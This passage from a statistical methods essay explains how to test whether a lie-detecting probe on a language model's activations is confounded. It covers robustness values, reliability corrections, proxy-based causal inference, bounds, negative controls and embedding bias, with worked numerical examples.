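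This is hard to apply to something like tone, which has no natural unit. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore express the same bias in shares of variance. Let R²_label be the share of the label's variance that the omitted variable explains, once the measured confounders have explained what they can. Let R²_score be the corresponding share for the score, after both the label and the measured confounders. Then

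|bias| = √(R²_score · R²_label / (1 − R²_label)) · sd(score) / sd(label)

where each standard deviation is that of the variance still unexplained at the same stage. The estimate itself equals f · sd(score) / sd(label), where f = |r| / √(1 − r²) and r is the partial correlation between score and label. The omitted variable therefore explains the whole estimate when the square root reaches f.

The robustness value is the answer when the two shares are equal. Setting both to RV gives RV/√(1 − RV) = f, and solving for RV gives

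RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For a partial correlation of 0.2, f² = 0.04/0.96 = 0.0417 and RV = 0.184. An omitted variable could bring the estimate to zero if it explained 18.4% of the remaining variance of both the label and the score, but not if it explained less than 18.4% of each. For comparison, a yes-or-no feature would explain about 18% of the label's variance if 71% of the lies and 29% of the truths had it.

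| Partial correlation | Robustness value | Share of the label needed if the omitted variable explains all of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 18.4% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 26.9% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 43.4% | 25% |

If one share is above the robustness value and the other is below it, the researcher has to go back to the formula. For example, with a partial correlation of 0.2, a variable that explained half of the score's remaining variance would need to explain only 7.7% of the label's remaining variance to overturn the result.

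The last column shows the extreme case, in which the omitted variable explains all the variance in the score that the label and the measured confounders do not. Cinelli and Hazlett consider this needlessly pessimistic in most cases. In a survey, for example, some of the remaining variance is noise that no confounder could explain. But a probe's score is a fixed function of the text, so the omitted features of the text jointly determine the rest of the score. A researcher who worries about omitted text features in general, rather than a particular one, should take the 4% seriously.

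The formula covers such combinations. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett explain in *sensemakr*, a guide to their software for these calculations, that the omitted variable can stand for any number of variables, including nonlinear effects of confounders already in the regression. In that case, the formula gives an upper limit on the bias. It applies to the coefficient in a linear regression, not to an AUROC, so the researcher would use it on the held-out scores of a probe she has already trained.

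More data hardly changes these figures. A partial correlation of 0.2 has a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 6.4 with 1,000 answers and about 65 with 100,000, but the robustness value is 18.4% in both cases. Sample size does affect a stricter version, which measures how much confounding would make the result statistically insignificant rather than reduce it to zero. At the 5% level, this is 13.2% with 1,000 answers and 17.9% with 100,000.

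In some data sets, including many that compare tests with deployment, all the prompts from one source share a label. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends the formula to such cases, where whole groups receive the same treatment.

### Is confounding of that strength plausible?

A robustness value of 18% is informative only alongside an argument that no omitted variable is that strong. Cinelli and Hazlett make such an argument for a survey of refugees from Darfur, which found that people injured in attacks on their villages favoured peace more than others did. The robustness value was 13.9%. Within each village the violence was mostly indiscriminate, except that the attackers singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed. Cinelli and Hazlett calculate that a confounder as strong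 as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes and 1% of that in injuries. Such a confounder could not eliminate the result, and even one three times as strong would leave a third of the estimate.

Length is the obvious benchmark for a probe. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, length alone separated plausible from specious claims with an AUROC of 0.81. If lengths follow a bell-shaped distribution, length would explain about 28% of the label's variance. Another feature that differed as much between the two kinds of claim would therefore exceed the 18% threshold for the label. Whether the result held would then depend on how strongly the probe's score responded to that feature.

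The comparison can mislead even if the omitted variable is no stronger than length. Cinelli and Hazlett show this with a simulation, which can be retold for a probe by treating the label as a degree of dishonesty. Length and detail are unrelated and have identical effects on the label and on the score, while dishonesty has no effect on the score. After adjusting for length, the researcher gets an estimate of 0.5, which is entirely due to detail. She finds that length explains 33% of the label's variance and 10% of the score's. Entering these figures into the formula reduces the estimate only to 0.31, so she wrongly concludes that a confounder like length could not explain her result.

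Her figures for length underestimate the strength of detail, which explains 50% of the label's remaining variance and 33% of the score's. One reason is that she calculated length's share from the label's full variance. Once length is in the regression, less variance is left, so an equally strong variable explains a larger share of it. The other reason is that length and detail both affect the label. Among answers with the same label, longer ones tend to have less detail, which hides part of length's influence on the score. Cinelli and Hazlett derive bounds that correct both errors, and in this simulation the corrected benchmark brings the estimate to zero, as it should.

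These bounds cover only the part of the omitted variable that the measured confounders do not predict. This matters for text because length, detail and tone usually vary together. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) cites work showing that earlier sensitivity methods can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness when the measured confounders correlate with the omitted variable.

Researchers also need to justify their choice of benchmark. Gender was a good choice in Darfur because of what was known about the attacks. Interpretability researchers tend to measure length because it is easy to count, but that doesn't make it the strongest confounder. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that weak benchmarks make a result look safer than it is, and they decline to set a threshold for a good robustness value.

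### Correcting for a known reliability

The omitted variable may be the part of a known confounder that a proxy doesn't capture. In the earlier proxy model, the confounder correlates at 0.7 with both the label and the score. After adjustment for a rating with a reliability of 0.8, it still explains 16% of the label's remaining variance and 14% of the score's. A result with a robustness value of 18% would survive that much confounding, but not the 37% and 27% that remain when the rating's reliability is 0.4.

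A researcher who knows the reliability can correct for it directly. With x, y, z and λ again standing for the label, the score, the rating and its reliability, dividing the rating's correlations with x and y by √λ recovers those of the true confounder U. Putting these into the partial-correlation formula gives

r(x,y | U) = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz/λ) / √((1 − r_xz²/λ)(1 − r_yz²/λ))

Suppose the label and the score correlate at 0.4 with each other, and each correlates at 0.5 with a rating of question difficulty. Ordinary adjustment assumes λ = 1 and leaves a partial correlation of 0.2, as in the example above. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

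| Assumed reliability of the rating | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 0.625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 |

The corrected correlation is zero when the rating's reliability λ equals r_xz·r_yz/r_xy, which is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 here. Any study that adjusts for a rating could report this break-even reliability, since calculating it takes only three correlations. In this example it is worryingly high, because even a judge that correctly labels questions as hard or easy 90% of the time has a reliability of only 0.64 if half the questions are hard. The corrected correlation would then be 0.02.

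The researcher can estimate the reliability by checking a random sample of the ratings against careful human judgements, if she trusts them. She could also collect two ratings of every question. If they are equally reliable and their errors are independent, their correlation equals the reliability. Two language models are likely to share some errors, which would make their ratings look more reliable than they are and the correction too small. The correction also assumes that the errors do not depend on the label, and it magnifies chance error in the correlations with the rating.

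### What two proxies allow

With two suitable proxies, the researcher does not need to know the reliability of either. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove this in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*. The proxies have different roles:

- Proxy z may be linked to the label, but it must have no link with the score except through the confounder and the label.
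- Proxy w may be linked to the score, but it must have no link with the label or with z except through the confounder.

In the linear case, the researcher fits two regressions:

y = α₀ + α₁z + α₂x
w = β₀ + β₁z + β₂x

The corrected coefficient of the label is α₂ − α₁·β₂/β₁. The label cannot affect w, so β₂ can differ from zero only because of the confounder. It measures, on the scale of w, the confounding that the label still carries after adjustment for z. Because z is linked to both w and the score y only through the confounder, multiplying β₂ by α₁/β₁ converts this confounding to the scale of y. Subtracting the result from α₂ leaves the effect of the label on the score.

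Suppose two ratings of difficulty each correlate at 0.5 with the label and the score, as before, and at 0.7 with each other. With all variables standardised, α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.2, β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.2, so the corrected coefficient is 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.07. *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an equivalent procedure that needs only standard software. The researcher regresses w on the label and z, then regresses the score on the label and the fitted values of w. The paper also extends the procedure to counts and yes-or-no outcomes.

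The general result requires a rank condition. For a confounder with k levels, differences in z must shift the distribution of w in enough separate ways to tell all k levels apart, among both the lies and the truths. If questions are either hard or easy, the condition is just that the two proxies correlate within each class, which she can check in her data. If questions are easy, medium or hard, a rating with two values is too coarse to meet it. Miao and colleagues show that with three values for w and two for z, she could still test whether the label has any effect, but not estimate its size.

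Two measures of the style of the same answers will rarely meet the independence requirements. Lying can change how an answer is written, so the label affects any measure of its style. Liu and colleagues point out that if the label affects w, the data cannot distinguish the true coefficient from one shifted by an unknown amount. The condition on z fails too, because the model has read the text. If z counts exclamation marks, the activations may reflect the marks themselves as well as the tone they are supposed to indicate. Two raters may also make the same errors because they respond to the same cues. If shared errors raised the correlation between the ratings in the example from 0.7 to 0.85, the corrected coefficient would be 0.15 instead of 0.07.

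Proxies from outside the text have a better chance. For question difficulty, z could be the share of students who answered correctly, and w the accuracy of an unrelated model on the same question. Neither number appears in the prompt. But questions that are hard for students are not always hard for the model under study, and a misleading phrase in a question could both fool the students and change the activations.

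### Bounds from a single proxy

*Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds on causal effects for cases where the rank condition fails or only one proxy is available. One version uses a proxy like z to bound the average score that the questions behind the lies would have received if the model had answered them truthfully. Under certain assumptions, if the truths are grouped by rating, this average lies between the lowest and highest group averages.

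The assumptions are weaker but still substantial. One requires, roughly, that the truths could be reweighted by rating, with no negative weights, to match the lies' mix of difficulty. The earlier example with a difficulty judge violates this assumption. In that example, 90% of the lies answered hard questions, the judge was right 90% of the time, and the score reflected only difficulty. The lies would therefore average 0.9 even if the model had answered the same questions truthfully. But only half of the truths rated "hard" answer hard questions, so no reweighting can reach 90%. The truths average 0.50 in the group rated "hard" and 0.01 in the group rated "easy", so the bounds would put the effect of lying between 0.40 and 0.89, when it is zero.

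With a judge that is right 99% of the time, the requirement holds, and the bounds run from about −0.02 to 0.90. They now include the correct answer but barely narrow it down. These bounds are most informative when the truths' average score varies little between ratings, because then there is little confounding for the proxy to reveal. A researcher with several valid proxies can calculate bounds from each and keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. Ghassami and colleagues also give bounds for two proxies that violate the requirements about the label and the score, provided the proxies are independent of each other given the label and the confounders.

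### Negative controls

A negative control outcome is one that the confounder can affect but the target property cannot. If the label predicts that outcome, some confounding probably remains. Epidemiologists widely use such outcomes to detect confounding. The random labels of a control task cannot serve this purpose.

For a probe study, the researcher could run the model again on all 1,000 questions, asking for a truthful answer every time. She could then apply the same probe and compare its scores with the *original* lie labels. Whether the model lied on the first run cannot affect its honest answers on the second, but the questions still have the same difficulty, topic and expected length.

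In the first lie-probe example, where the score was T + 0.8N and the question determined the length, lies scored 1.64 higher than truths on average. On the honest run, the questions that had produced lies still scored 0.64 higher, and the AUROC for the old labels was 0.90. Subtracting the 0.64 due to the questions from the original gap leaves 1, the true effect of lying. This subtraction is valid only if a question affects the score equally in honest and dishonest answers, but detecting the confound doesn't require that assumption.

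This control accounts only for confounds in the questions themselves. It cannot detect a response to the wording of the instruction to lie, since that wording is absent from the honest run. It also works best when the model is told to lie. If the model lied without being told to, the honest run might also contain traces of whatever leads it to lie on those questions, and a positive result would be ambiguous.

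The honest run's score could also serve as the proxy w, because the label cannot affect it. The researcher would still need a suitable z.

### When the confounder is a whole text

It is unclear how many studies of model internals have used these methods. Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, apply sensitivity analysis to a closely related problem. Researchers who want to hold a text fixed often adjust for an embedding, a vector that summarises it, and the embedding may leave out something important. If two quantities are independent given the text, adjusting for the embedding leaves a correlation between them of

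|c| · √(R²₁ · R²₂)

R²₁ and R²₂ are the shares of each quantity's remaining variance that the full text would explain beyond the embedding, and c is the correlation between the two parts the embedding missed. An embedding can therefore miss a lot without causing bias, as long as what it misses about one quantity is uncorrelated with what it misses about the other.

In one experiment, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote a reader's comment on each of 3,000 online posts and, in a separate run, a summary of the post. Because the runs were independent, only the post could connect the sentiment of the comment with that of the summary. The two sentiments correlated at 0.516. Adjusting for embeddings from two standard text encoders left correlations of 0.215 and 0.232. Adjusting for the model's own activations, averaged over the prompt at the last layer, left a correlation of about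 the same size.

This is a reason not to treat a model's activations as a complete control for the text it has read. The activations may still contain the missing information. Thams and Lundborg note that averaging over tokens may have discarded it, or that the regressions may have failed to recover it from so few posts.

Their remedy is to state in advance how much an embedding might miss. Suppose an analyst accepts that the embedding's predictions of both quantities have a mean squared error up to 10% larger than the best predictions from the text. What the embedding misses could then create a correlation of up to 0.091. A measured correlation of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02 would have a p-value below 10⁻⁸ in the ordinary test, but 0.07 after allowing for this bias.

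The allowance is hard to choose. In the experiment, using half the correct value of √(R²₁ · R²₂) gave false positives almost as often as making no allowance. Using the full value gave none, but the test then detected only the strongest real links, because it assumes that c is 1 and c was actually between 0.64 and 0.72. Thams and Lundborg knew the correct values only because they had the model write 20 more comments and summaries for every post. Unlike sociologists, interpretability researchers can often rerun what they study in this way.

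### What a study should report

Cinelli and Hazlett propose adding a few columns to the usual regression table. For a probe study, a useful minimum would be:

- the partial correlation between the probe's score and the label, the confounders held fixed, and the number of items
- the robustness value, both for an estimate of zero and for the loss of statistical significance, together with the extreme case (18.4%, 13.2% and 4% in the example with 1,000 answers)
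- corrected benchmarks for the strongest measured confounders, with reasons to think that nothing omitted is stronger
- for every confounder measured by a rating, the reliability at which the result disappears and the evidence that the actual reliability is higher
- at least one negative control outcome, with its AUROC and standard error
- for any correction that uses two proxies, the reasons to believe that their errors are independent and that neither proxy has a forbidden link with the label or the score
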